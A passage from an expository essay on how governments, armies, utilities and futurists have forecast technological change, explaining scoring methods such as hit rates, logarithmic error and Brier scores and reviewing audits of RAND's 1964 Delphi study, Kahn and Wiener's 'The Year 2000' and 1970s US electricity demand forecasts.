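# How Institutions Forecast Technological Change, and How Accurate They Have Been

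## What counts as a technology forecast and how its accuracy is measured

Technology forecasting means stating in advance what machines, materials and processes will be able to do, when they will appear, what they will cost and how many people will use them. Governments do it to decide which research to fund, and companies to decide which products and factories to pay for. Armed forces do it because a major weapons programme now commonly takes about two decades from concept to first operation, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). People have made such forecasts for more than a century. Forecasting began to become a structured discipline only after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter most to its military, according to the US National Research Council's *Persistent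 Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010).

Many of these forecasts are now old enough to check. A common verdict is that they are too low because institutions assume linear growth while technology grows exponentially. Whether that is true depends partly on which institutional statements count as predictions and how large an error counts as a failure.

### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and targets

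Suppose a transport ministry publishes a figure of 10 million electric cars on the road in 2035, and the actual number turns out to be 15 million. If the ministry said it expected 10 million, it made a forecast, which was too low by a third of the actual number. If it said its model gives 10 million provided the purchase subsidy ends in 2028, and parliament then kept the subsidy, the outcome doesn't show whether the model was accurate. If 10 million was one of four futures in a planning document, with no probability attached, its accuracy can't be scored. If it was a target, the ministry exceeded it, and the difference is not a forecast error.

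Climate scientists have had to distinguish these terms for decades, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines most of them in a glossary, *Annex VII*. There, a projection is a possible future course of some quantity, often computed with a model, and it holds only under assumptions that may or may not come true. A scenario is a plausible description of the future based on consistent assumptions about what drives it, and the IPCC says scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an online textbook from OTexts, defines goals, or targets, as "what you would like to have happen" and planning as the work of making the forecast match the goal. It says businesses frequently confuse forecasts, goals and plans.

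Institutions are still responsible for the assumptions behind their projections, because they choose them. If the ministry assumes in every edition that the subsidy will end, and parliament renews it every time, the model may be sound but the published number useless to whoever has to build the charging stations. When a projection is far from the outcome, a reader should therefore check whether the assumptions held. If they did, the model failed; otherwise, it matters whether the institution had good reason to expect its assumptions to fail. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) is a useful precedent because it compares the agency's projections with actual outcomes, even though the agency maintains there that they are not statements of what will happen.

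Auditors sometimes turn conditional forecasts into unconditional ones. When Kott and Perconti collected predictions from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020, they found that many were conditional, such as "if research on Z goes well, X could be available by 2020". They rewrote each of these as a flat statement that X will be available by 2020. This makes scoring possible, but the score measures the accuracy of a stronger claim than the original author made.

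A forecast can also fail because people believed it and acted to prevent what it predicted. John Vanston, a forecasting consultant, holds that the best forecasts often do not come true for this reason. The National Research Council likewise prefers to judge a forecast by whether it led to better decisions than its readers would have made without it. This is a reasonable test of usefulness, but it is much harder to apply than a test of accuracy because it requires knowing what people would otherwise have done. An institution with a poor record could also use it to excuse its errors indefinitely.

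### Performance, date and use

Technology forecasters predict three kinds of things. The first is performance or cost, such as the number of components on a chip or the dollars per watt of a solar panel. The second is a date, such as the year someone first demonstrates a working device. The third is how widely a technology is used, such as how many people buy it or how much of a country's electricity comes from it.

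A technology's performance and its adoption often don't advance together. A device may work for decades before anyone but enthusiasts buys it, and a cheap one may spread quickly without getting any better. People who score old forecasts have therefore had to choose which to measure. TechCast, a long-running forecasting project that Kott and Perconti describe, asks for the year in which a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Kott and Perconti chose not to count adoption because, they argue, armies often leave a new weapon unused until a war makes them need it, and wars depend on politics. They counted a prediction as true if somebody, anywhere in the technologically developed world, had built the system and qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or put it into even experimental use.

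Under that rule, a forecast of a weapon can count as successful even if no army ever ordered the weapon. This is fair to a forecaster who was asked about engineering, but it would not help a planner who had built a factory to make the weapon. Most of the costly institutional forecasts, those for power stations or government budgets, are about use.

### Straight lines, doublings and S-curves

Critics who say that institutions think in straight lines mean that they expect growth to be linear rather than exponential. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage. If a quantity rose from 50 to 100 over the past year, both patterns fit the two observations perfectly. But after five more years, adding 50 annually gives 350, while growing by 100% annually gives 3,200.

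An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The standard S-curve is the logistic curve. With a ceiling of 1,000, the logistic curve that passes through 50 a year ago and 100 today is 1,000 / (1 + 9 × (9/19)^t), where t is the number of years from now. Another logistic curve, with a ceiling of 10,000, passes through the same two points.

| Years from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
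|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 |
| S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | 100 | 190 | 331 | 511 | 688 | 823 |
| S-curve, ceiling 10,000 | 100 | 199 | 392 | 758 | 1,416 | 2,490 |
| Exponential | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

After one more year, the straight line would already fit poorly if any of the other three curves were correct. But nobody could tell the exponential from the S-curve with the high ceiling, because they differ by half of one per cent and ordinary measurement error is much larger than that. The early data contain almost no information about where the ceiling lies. A forecaster who expects growth to slow must base that belief on something else, such as physics or the size of the market, and may well be right about the slowdown but badly wrong about its date.

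Forecasters fit S-curves to past data. The National Research Council lists two common versions, Gompertz and Fisher–Pry analysis, as ways to judge when a product is nearing maturity and a newer one is likely to replace it. The Council warns that extending any trend assumes the forces that produced it will persist, which applies to linear trends as much as to exponential ones.

### Scoring dates

The simplest way to score a forecast of a date is to count it as a hit if the event happened close enough to the stated year. The share of hits is the hit rate, which depends on the margin allowed. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) allowed a margin on either side of 30% of the forecast horizon, which is the time between making the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 has a horizon of twenty years,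 so it is a hit if the event happened from 2004 to 2016. A forecast made in 2005 for 2010 is a hit only if the event happened between the middle of 2008 and the middle of 2011. A fixed margin of three years would be stricter on the older forecast and more lenient on the newer one, and could easily reverse a comparison between long and short horizons.

A hit rate doesn't show how far off a forecast was, but the actual year minus the forecast year does. Suppose a panel expected three devices in 2010, and they arrived in 2002, 2010 and 2018. The signed errors are −8, 0 and +8 years, which average zero. The absolute errors, which ignore the sign, average 5.3 years. A signed average shows whether forecasters tend to be optimistic or pessimistic, but it can be near zero even when individual forecasts are far off. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the wait for a technology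 about as often as they underestimated it, which is evidence against a general bias in one direction but doesn't show how large the errors were.

Devices that have not arrived are hard to score because they have no arrival date. If one of the three were still missing in 2026, its error would be at least sixteen years and growing, and an auditor who left it out would make the panel's forecasts look more accurate than they were.

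The study by Kott and Perconti shows most clearly how much the rule matters, because they applied several rules to the same 81 forecasts. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with partial credit between. The average grade was 0.76, 81% of the statements earned at least half credit, and 89% pointed to a line of research that had advanced and still had funding. The last figure includes forecasts of systems nobody has yet built, so it measures whether the forecasters were interested in the right things, which is worth knowing but is not accuracy in the ordinary sense.

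None of these figures covers technologies that nobody predicted, because an audit that starts from a list of old predictions can't find them. Kott and Perconti call this omission perhaps the more profound limitation of their work, and one common to the whole literature. Failing to foresee a weapon is at least as serious for an army as predicting one that never arrives.

### Scoring quantities

The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts of a quantity is percentage error, the gap between forecast and outcome divided by the outcome. It treats high and low forecasts unequally, which matters for the argument about exponential growth. A forecast of 350 is 89% too low if the outcome is 3,200, while a forecast of 3,200 is 814% too high if the outcome is 350, even though both are off by a factor of about nine. If a quantity cannot fall below zero, a low forecast can be off by at most 100%, but the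 error of a high forecast has no limit. An audit that uses average percentage error therefore penalizes institutions less for underestimating a boom than for predicting one that never comes.

Logarithmic error, the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome, removes the asymmetry. In base 2 it counts doublings, so the error here is 3.2 doublings whether the forecast is too high or too low. It can also be converted into time. If a quantity doubles every year, a forecast that is 3.2 doublings too low is 3.2 years behind, and the quantity passes the level forecast for year five before the end of year two.

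Percentage errors can also be misleadingly large when the actual outcome is close to zero. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Comparison of AEO Reference case projections with realized outcomes, 1994-2021*, a table covering nearly three decades of its Annual Energy Outlook (AEO), lists an average error of 8.9% for total natural gas consumption and 284.9% for net imports of natural gas. The error for net imports was so large because the United States was changing from a net importer to a net exporter, so the denominator was passing through zero. The table also records how often the projections were too high, which, like a signed error, shows the direction of the misses. For total energy consumption, the average error was 9.2%, and 81.3% of the projections were too high.

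The choice of measure can change which forecast counts as more accurate. Suppose the truth is the S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000, and two analysts who don't understand the curve forecast it, one with a straight line and one with doublings. For the first two years the doubling forecast is closer. In year three the outcome is 511, while the straight line gives 250 and doubling gives 800. The straight line is now closer by percentage error, 51% to 57%, but doubling is still closer by logarithmic error, because 511 is about twice 250 and 800 is only 1.6 times 511. From year four onwards the straight line is closer by both measures. The IPCC glossary is surely right that no single measure can summarise the quality of a forecast, and a claim that some institution's linear forecast "beat" an exponential one means little without a stated horizon and measure.

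### Scoring probabilities

When a forecaster attaches probabilities to predictions, an auditor can assess their accuracy in more detail. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match the frequency of events. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen.

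Suppose that in 2015 a panel gave five devices an 80% chance of being on sale by 2025 and another five a 40% chance. Four of the 80% devices and one of the 40% devices were on sale by then. The Brier score is the average squared gap between each forecast and its outcome, which is 1 if the device arrived and 0 if it did not. For the 80% devices, the squared gap is 0.2², or 0.04, for each of the four that arrived and 0.8², or 0.64, for the one that did not. For the 40% devices, it is 0.6², or 0.36, for the one that arrived and 0.4², or 0.16, for each of the four that did not. These add up to 1.80, and dividing by the ten forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.18.

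Other panels, facing the same ten outcomes, might have given other numbers.

| Probabilities for the two groups | On the right side of 50% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 8 of 10 | 0.18 |
| 80% and 20% | 8 of 10 | 0.16 |
| 100% and 0% | 8 of 10 | 0.20 |
| 50% for everything | takes no side | 0.25 |

The top three panels have the same hit rate but different Brier scores, and the panel that claimed certainty is penalized for its two mistakes. Lower Brier scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

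The panel was perfectly calibrated at 80%, since four in five of those devices arrived. Its 40% forecasts were too high, since only one in five of those devices did. That gap of 20 percentage points is 0.04 when squared. Because it affects half of the forecasts, it adds 0.02 to the panel's Brier score, which is the entire difference between this panel's score and that of the panel that gave 80% and 20%. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, reports calibration in the same squared units. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, quotes his explanation that a score of 0.04 means an average gap of 20 percent.

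Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still be uninformative. The panel that gave every device a 50% chance was perfectly calibrated, because five of the ten arrived, but its forecasts gave no indication of which five. They lacked discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that do not. Ten forecasts are also far too few to establish either property. If one more of the 40% devices had arrived, the original panel would have been perfectly calibrated.

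### Why a score needs a baseline

A score of 0.18 shows skill only if it beats what someone with no knowledge of the individual devices would have scored. Five of the ten devices arrived, so a person who said 50% each time would have scored 0.25, and the panel improved on that by 28%. If nine had arrived, someone who knew only that most such devices turn up and said 90% each time would have scored 0.09, and a panel with 0.18 would have done twice as badly.

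*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, gives two extreme examples of forecasts that score well without showing skill. Anyone can make many correct forecasts by predicting that the world's population will exceed 5 billion in ten years, or be well calibrated by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. Muehlhauser suggests comparing forecasts with a baseline, either a poll of educated people taken at the time of the original forecast or, where the data exist, a simple linear extrapolation of the earlier trend.

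I think a straight-line extrapolation can be too easy a baseline for technology forecasts, but so can the alternatives. A straight line is easy to beat when the quantity is doubling, as is an extrapolation that assumes continued doubling once growth has flattened.

 A careful audit uses both.

Forecasters can be compared with random guessing when a question has a fixed list of possible answers. Tetlock wrote his questions so that the answers were mutually exclusive and covered every case, for instance whether a state's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. A random guesser would be right a third of the time on that question, which gives a baseline for judging experts. A prediction that a device will appear around 2010 has no such list of answers. Fye and colleagues built a random-guess model for dates, but Muehlhauser said in a footnote published by Open Philanthropy that he did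 not find it convincing.

### Why old forecasts teach less than one would hope

Muehlhauser wanted to know how much to rely on forecasts that look ten or more years ahead. He looked for systematic audits of old forecasts and commissioned a new one, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). He concluded that the historical record was very hard to learn from, and gave seven reasons.

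Vague wording comes first on his list. A 1977 forecast put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon, which anyone can check against the statistics. Forecasters in 1964 predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991, but they didn't define "wide access". The internet had thousands of users long before it had billions, so whether the forecast was right depends on which number the phrase means.

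Even a precisely worded forecast is hard to check if the data are missing. In 1967 a forecaster predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in the year 2000. The auditors found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Accuracy is also hard to judge when forecasts lack probabilities. Getting half of the predictions right is a fine result for a forecaster who claimed 50% confidence and a terrible one for a forecaster who claimed 90%, but most of the old forecasters gave no confidence level or wrote only "likely". Muehlhauser's fourth reason is the lack of a baseline.

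These four complaints apply most strongly to lists of future inventions, and less to the figures that energy agencies and chip makers publish year after year. A forecast in megawatts is precise, official statistics usually exist to check it against, and earlier figures in the series provide a baseline. These series still tend to lack probabilities, so an auditor can measure how far off the institution was but not whether it was overconfident.

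The complaint about incentives applies fully to institutions. Muehlhauser found that even the most prominent long-range studies seem never to have been checked for accuracy by the people who produced or paid for them. Few of the studies had several forecasters compete by answering the same questions. Forecasters who don't expect their forecasts to be checked have little reason to prefer an accurate number to one that pleases the client.

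His sixth reason is that the old studies cannot establish whether a method made forecasts more accurate. If an audit finds that statistical models outperformed expert panels, the modellers may have had the better method, or they may have taken on easier questions, since people build models where data are plentiful. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an experiment that assigns methods to questions at random, or some equally strong design, and none of the old studies had one.

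The last consideration is relevance, because accuracy on one kind of question may be poor evidence of accuracy on another. Most forecasts in Tetlock's later project, the Good Judgment Project, looked one to six months ahead. Researchers also use "long-term" differently. Muehlhauser starts at ten years and Kott and Perconti studied horizons of twenty or more, while *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda for predicting artificial intelligence, applies the term to anything beyond five. The "long-term" results in Tetlock's 2005 book mostly concern forecasts three to five years out, but people have cited them as evidence about the distant future. Muehlhauser would prefer a series of well-designed experiments, each taking at least ten years to produce a result, that test several methods on many long-range questions.

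## Expert forecasts and Delphi panels, 1890 to the 1970s

### American predictions, 1890 to 1940

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) was an early attempt to check old forecasts in bulk. It compared predictions that Americans made in those years, when electric light, cars, aircraft and radio came into general use, with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980), a sceptical review of research on expert forecasters, gives the number of predictions as 1,556.

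This was a lenient count, because a prediction from 1900 went on the favourable side even if it was still only coming true in 1976. Deadlines would very probably have lowered the figure.

Wise also compared predictions of change with predictions of no change and found neither kind significantly more accurate. If these forecasters had erred mainly by failing to expect change, their predictions of no change should have been less accurate. But the comparison covers only whether change came, not how fast. A forecaster could correctly predict that cars would replace horses and still badly underestimate the number of cars.

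Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This is unsurprising, because a forecast that the telephone will empty the cities is correct only if the telephone spreads and people respond by leaving them.

Expertise helped very little. Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific subject. Armstrong interprets the same study slightly differently, saying that people with experience in the relevant field did a little better than outsiders. He also cites a 1950 study in which 26 experts forecast 123 events in the social and natural sciences, and expertise again had a small positive effect. He advises hiring the cheapest expert who knows the basics. But most of the research behind this advice is about finance, and only a few of the studies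 he reviews deal with technology.

Some individuals seem to have done much better. According to the Wilson Quarterly, Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, checked the dozens of predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* and judged about 80% of them at least partly right and 60% "extremely accurate". Wells may have had unusual foresight, but people are also more likely to score a book of predictions that is already famous for coming true. Wise's large sample is a better guide to how accurate a reader in 1910 could have expected the forecasts of the day to be.

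### Two government reports, 1937 and 1945

In 1937 a US government committee published *Technological Trends and National Policy, Including the Social Implications of New Inventions*. William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, directed the work. According to Time's *Whither Technology?*, the report ran to 450,000 words, and President Roosevelt took it with him on a weekend cruise down the Potomac. The committee considered the social effects of inventions as well as the inventions themselves, and Wise found that Americans of the period were weakest at predicting such effects.

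The second report came out of the war. General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, worried that a future enemy could strike far more suddenly and destructively than Japan had at Pearl Harbor. He asked the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán to assemble a group of scientists and recommend how the air force should use the science of the coming decades. The group delivered *Toward New Horizons* in 1945 and later became a permanent advisory board. The US Air Force's *Technology Horizons* lists the 1945 report as the first of six such studies, roughly one per decade until 1995.

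The influence of *Toward New Horizons* is easier to establish than its accuracy. The Air Force describes these studies as visions of the advances it should pursue, which makes them targets as much as forecasts. If scientists say that a missile is feasible and the Air Force funds it for that reason, its arrival shows that they understood the engineering, but not that they could have predicted the missile without influencing the decision to build it. An energy agency forecasting how many solar panels the public will buy has no such influence over the result.

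### How the Delphi survey worked

Because no single expert is very reliable, Armstrong passes on a recommendation to ask six to ten. Bringing them together creates problems, however. A good speaker can win support for a weak argument, people dislike abandoning an opinion they have defended in public, and a visible majority attracts followers. Researchers at RAND, a research organisation that began as an arm of the US Air Force, developed the Delphi survey from the late 1940s to avoid these problems. The experts answer questionnaires without knowing who else is on the panel. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and ask again.

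In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the method to look ten to fifty years ahead. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people per panel answered each one.

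On the science panel, for example, the first questionnaire asked members to list inventions and breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items. In the second round, members gave the probability that each item would arrive in each of several periods, the last of them after 2013. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to work out the year by which each member thought an item had a 50% chance of happening. They took the median of those years as the panel's forecast and also reported the quartiles, the two years between which the middle half of the answers fell.

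The answers on ten of the 49 items were already close enough to call a consensus. In the third questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer reported the consensus on these items (reliable weather forecasts, for instance, would take more than 5 but less than 35 years) and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to explain why. They also asked again about 17 of the other 39 items, rewording some because members seemed to have understood them differently. Members whose dates fell far from the majority's had to give a reason. The fourth questionnaire showed the majority view beside the minority's reasons, and the members answered one last time.

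Two items went through all of these steps. One was about correcting hereditary defects by modifying genes, and the other was about the widespread, socially accepted use of drugs to change personality.

| Round | Gene modification: median | Middle half of answers | Personality drugs: median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1993 | 1982–2033 | 2050 | 1984–2050 |
| Third | 2000 | 1989–2015 | 2000 | 1980–2033 |
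| Fourth | 2000 | 1990–2010 | 1983 | 1980–2000 |

The forecast for personality drugs moved 67 years in two rounds. Before the final round, members had read a minority's argument that the drugs would take fifty years or more, because research had barely begun and public hostility would delay their use. The median date still came out 17 years earlier than in the previous round. It is hard to say why, because the question's wording and the panel's membership had both changed. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that clearer questions had narrowed the range of answers after the second round, and were even less sure what had shifted the medians.

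On the questions that Gordon and Helmer asked more than once, the final range of answers was typically five-eighths as wide as the first. But experts can converge without getting closer to the truth. Gordon and Helmer conceded that feedback on the group's opinion exerts a mild, anonymous social pressure, and that they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), also a RAND publication, Sackman concluded that the conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that users should replace it with properly tested questionnaires and experiments.

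Gordon and Helmer had defended the method by arguing that governments plan decades ahead whether or not anyone has a sound theory of the future. Planners will therefore use intuition anyway, they argued, and it is better to collect it systematically from people who know the subject. This is a good argument against casual guessing, but it doesn't answer Sackman, who wanted to improve the questionnaire rather than abandon it.

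### What the RAND panels expected

The final medians ranged from the late 1960s to "never", which was the space panel's answer on stationing a military force on the Moon.

| Development | Median year | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication system | 1968 | 1967–1970 |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | 1972–1988 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in management | 1979 | 1977–1997 |
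| Controlled thermonuclear (fusion) power | 1986 | 1980–2000 |
| Affordable, limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 |

Several of these dates were far too early. Fusion plants still don't supply commercial electricity, and no machine of 1990 could read an ordinary IQ test and score 150 on it. Gordon and Helmer also combined the panels' answers into short descriptions of the world in 1984 and 2000. The first included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus, and the second included a crewed landing on Mars. None of this has happened. The space panel agreed closely on events due within fifteen years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable its members expected to keep. For later events, the members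 had to guess how long governments would go on paying.

The population panel made the opposite mistake. Its median forecast was 5.1 billion people in 2000, 65% more than in 1963, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The world's population was growing by roughly 2% a year in the early 1960s. Continued growth at that rate would have given about 6.4 billion, and adding a constant 62 million people a year would have given 5.4 billion. The panel's forecast was lower than both because the experts expected birth control to slow growth much sooner than it did. The panel's confidence surprised Gordon and Helmer, who doubted that the forecast would have survived another round or two of examining the reasons behind it.

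In the same study, one group of experts was too optimistic about spacecraft and another underestimated exponential growth. Gordon and Helmer would have objected to treating every figure as a firm prediction. They said they were mapping possible futures rather than predicting a single one, and that no such survey could uncover the truly unexpected.

### Scoring the RAND forecasts

Mullins audited the study in 2018 and counted 11 of the 61 forecasts she could check as correct. That is 18%, although her report gives 16.4%, the figure for 10 out of 61. For most forecasts she used the same 30% rule for dates as Fye and colleagues. If a forecast gave a range of years, the event had to fall within it.

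Some of the 61 forecasts were hard to interpret. Mullins gives the example of a forecast that soldiers would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka, which dates from 1942, fits that description. She also cites the forecast of "general immunizations" against viruses and bacteria by 2000, which was unclear because vaccines against individual diseases had existed for decades. Her researchers assumed they were misreading the statements.

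They probably were, because of how Gordon and Helmer presented their results. Both phrases come from the short descriptions of 1984 and 2000. The weapons panel's list describes a cheap weapon that fires silent, plastic, match-lit projectiles, singly or in groups, which is nothing like a bazooka. The science panel's item reads "biochemical general immunization", which suggests one treatment that protects against infection in general. An auditor who works from the short descriptions is therefore scoring vaguer forecasts than the panels made.

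Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of the questions in their questionnaires, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous. They had sometimes asked for the date of something that could only develop gradually.

Even a good panel would not have scored close to 100%. The median is the date at which an event is as likely to come later as earlier, and Gordon and Helmer found that the experts' answers spread out in proportion to the horizon. For an event with a median date of 2000, the middle half of the answers typically ran from 1988 to 2024, but the 30% rule counts only dates from about 1989 to 2011. If the spread of answers had matched the real uncertainty exactly, roughly a third of events would have fallen within the 30% window and half within the wider range. The panels did considerably worse than either figure, so they were overconfident as well as uncertain, but they fell short by much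 less than the raw score of 18% suggests.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn made his name as a nuclear strategist at RAND and co-founded a rival research organisation, the Hudson Institute, in 1961. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became one of the best-known books of professional futurism. It lists a hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely to arrive before the century ended.

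Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities judge the list. Working independently, they placed each innovation on a five-point scale:

1. Bingo: a truly remarkable prediction that came true.
2. Okay: a good prediction that came true.
3. Not Yet: something that might still happen.
4. Oops: simply wrong.
5. What?: as in "What were they thinking?"

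Albright averaged the eight ratings, and an innovation counted as a success if its average was 2 or lower. About 45 of the hundred passed. The best-rated items included the pervasive use of computers in business, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and cheap worldwide communication "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". The worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and mining with nuclear explosives.

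The average conceals wide disagreement among the judges about how many innovations had happened. They agreed most about specific items such as the satellite broadcasts, and least about vague ones such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than this result justified. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each innovation had "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they would probably agree with it in 90 to 95% of cases. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) suggests that they may have expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to arrive, or may only have meant that most were individually likely, at perhaps 65 to 90% each. He prefers the first reading because Kahn and Wiener follow the list with 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they describe as even-money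 bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favor are a probability of 83%, so the hundred innovations on the main list should have been more likely than that.

This confidence gave Kahn and Wiener a poor Brier score, a measure of forecast error on which lower is better. If they gave every innovation a 92% chance and 45 happened, their score is 0.47. The gentler reading, 70% each, gives 0.31. A forecast of 50% for every innovation would have scored 0.25, better than either. Kahn and Wiener wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser replies that it contains hundreds of statements that most readers would naturally take for predictions.

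Accuracy varied widely by field. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* sorts the innovations into nine fields, including defence, aerospace, materials, health and transport. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than about 50%. Albright attributes this to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing and communication, which were visible in 1967. Lower costs let more people experiment, their experiments led to new uses, and the new uses kept the trends going. He recommends that forecasters look for other technologies with similar trends.

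This is plausible, but it is easier to say now than it would have been in 1967. Airliners had also been getting faster for decades, and today's are no faster than those of the 1960s. A forecaster needed to know which trends would last, and couldn't tell that just from seeing a trend. The computing questions may also have been easier, since businesses were already buying computers in 1967, whereas no human had been put into hibernation. Without a poll of what other informed people expected at the time, we can't tell from Albright's figures whether the computing forecasts did better because the forecasting was good or because the questions were easier.

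Even so, the result is relevant to the charge that experts expect linear progress, because Kahn and Wiener did best in the field with the strongest exponential growth. But they were not asked to predict quantities. A forecaster could foresee that businesses everywhere would use computers and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand about how powerful those computers would be.

Mullins also audited *The Year 2000* and counted 12 successes among 32 checkable forecasts, or 37.5%. Her rule is usually stricter than Albright's, but it is more lenient about some late arrivals. For a forecast made in 1967 about the year 2000, her 30% margin accepts any date between about 1990 and 2010. An innovation that arrived in 2005 could therefore pass her test, although it was too late for a list that ended in 2000. One that arrived in 1985 would satisfy Albright's judges but fail her test for being too early.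 A hit rate alone does not distinguish such early arrivals from things that never happened, so it is of little help in judging whether forecasters are too cautious.

### When forecasters grade themselves

Futurists who checked their own profession's forecasts have reported higher accuracy. *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (Hines, 2009) cites a review by Edward Cornish, a long-time editor of the magazine *The Futurist*, who checked 34 forecasts from a 1967 issue thirty years after it was published. He found that 23, or 68%, were right and 11 were wrong.

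Hines then graded 107 forecasts for 2025 that he and two colleagues had published in the 1990s, and judged two-thirds of them to be on track. He also asked more than a dozen fellow futurists to grade the same list. On a five-point scale where higher is better, his grades averaged 4.05 and theirs averaged 3.42, and his were higher in eight of the nine categories. One forecast was that energy use per person in advanced countries would fall by a third from its 1990 level. Hines wrote that this would not happen if present trends continued, but he rated it on track because he expected rising prices and a new sense of limits to change those trends.

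He attributes much of the disagreement to words such as "widespread", "routine" and "commonplace", which let each grader choose a threshold. They also let forecasters choose a threshold after the event. His experience is a reason to give less weight to the 68%, since Cornish was grading forecasts from his own magazine, and more to the lower figures from Albright's outside judges.

### National surveys

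By 1974 organisations had published hundreds of Delphi studies in the United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan. The Japanese government has regularly held national Delphi surveys of science and technology since 1971, and South Korea, Germany and Britain ran their own in the 1990s. Repeating a survey has an advantage over a one-off study like RAND's because the organisers can return to the earlier lists and publish how many of the topics have come about.

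The Japanese realisation rates include a category for partly realised topics, and how these are counted can greatly change the result. Suppose that of 100 old topics, 30 have fully come about, 40 have partly done so and 30 have not. The success rate is 30% if only complete successes count, 50% if partial ones count as half, and 70% if they count in full. Crabtree's figures for Wells have a similar gap, between 60% "extremely accurate" and 80% at least partly right.

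Partial credit is reasonable for a topic with several components, such as a treatment that works for some cancers but not others. But a realisation rate that ignores dates can't show whether the experts were too optimistic about timing. If a panel expected a device in 1985 and engineers built it in 2000, the topic counts as realised, even though a company that planned for 1985 would have waited fifteen years for its market. To detect optimism, an auditor has to compare the panel's median forecast date for each topic with the year it was realised.

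## Electricity and nuclear power plans built on exponential growth, 1960s to 1980s

American electric utilities had more to lose from a wrong forecast than the RAND panels did when they made predictions about fusion or moon bases. Utilities had a public obligation to provide enough power, and power stations took years to build, so they had to order plant long before anyone knew whether their demand forecasts were right. In the 1960s they planned on exponential growth, which had described demand well since the Second World War but stopped doing so in the early 1970s.

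### Seven per cent a year

For most of the period after the Second World War, US electricity consumption grew by 7% a year while prices steadily fell, according to *Electric Utilities*, a chapter in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. At that rate, demand doubles in just over ten years, so a utility with ten power stations would need about 20 of the same size after ten years and 39 after twenty.

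The Office of Technology Assessment told Congress in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984) that most utilities in the early 1970s forecast electricity demand by extending the past trend, without accounting for economic growth or how customers respond to prices. Demand grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, but by only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982.

| Demand, starting from 100 | After 10 years | After 20 years |
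|---|---|---|
| Growing 7% a year | 197 | 387 |
| Straight line, repeating the last year's increase | 165 | 231 |
| Growing 2.6% a year | 129 | 167 |

A utility that planned for 7% annual growth in demand when actual growth was 2.6% would have forecast 52% too much demand after ten years, and more than twice the actual demand after twenty. A straight-line forecast would have been much closer, but still 28% too high after ten years. Planners who forecast in a straight line, the mistake critics usually attribute to institutions, would therefore also have overbuilt, but by less.

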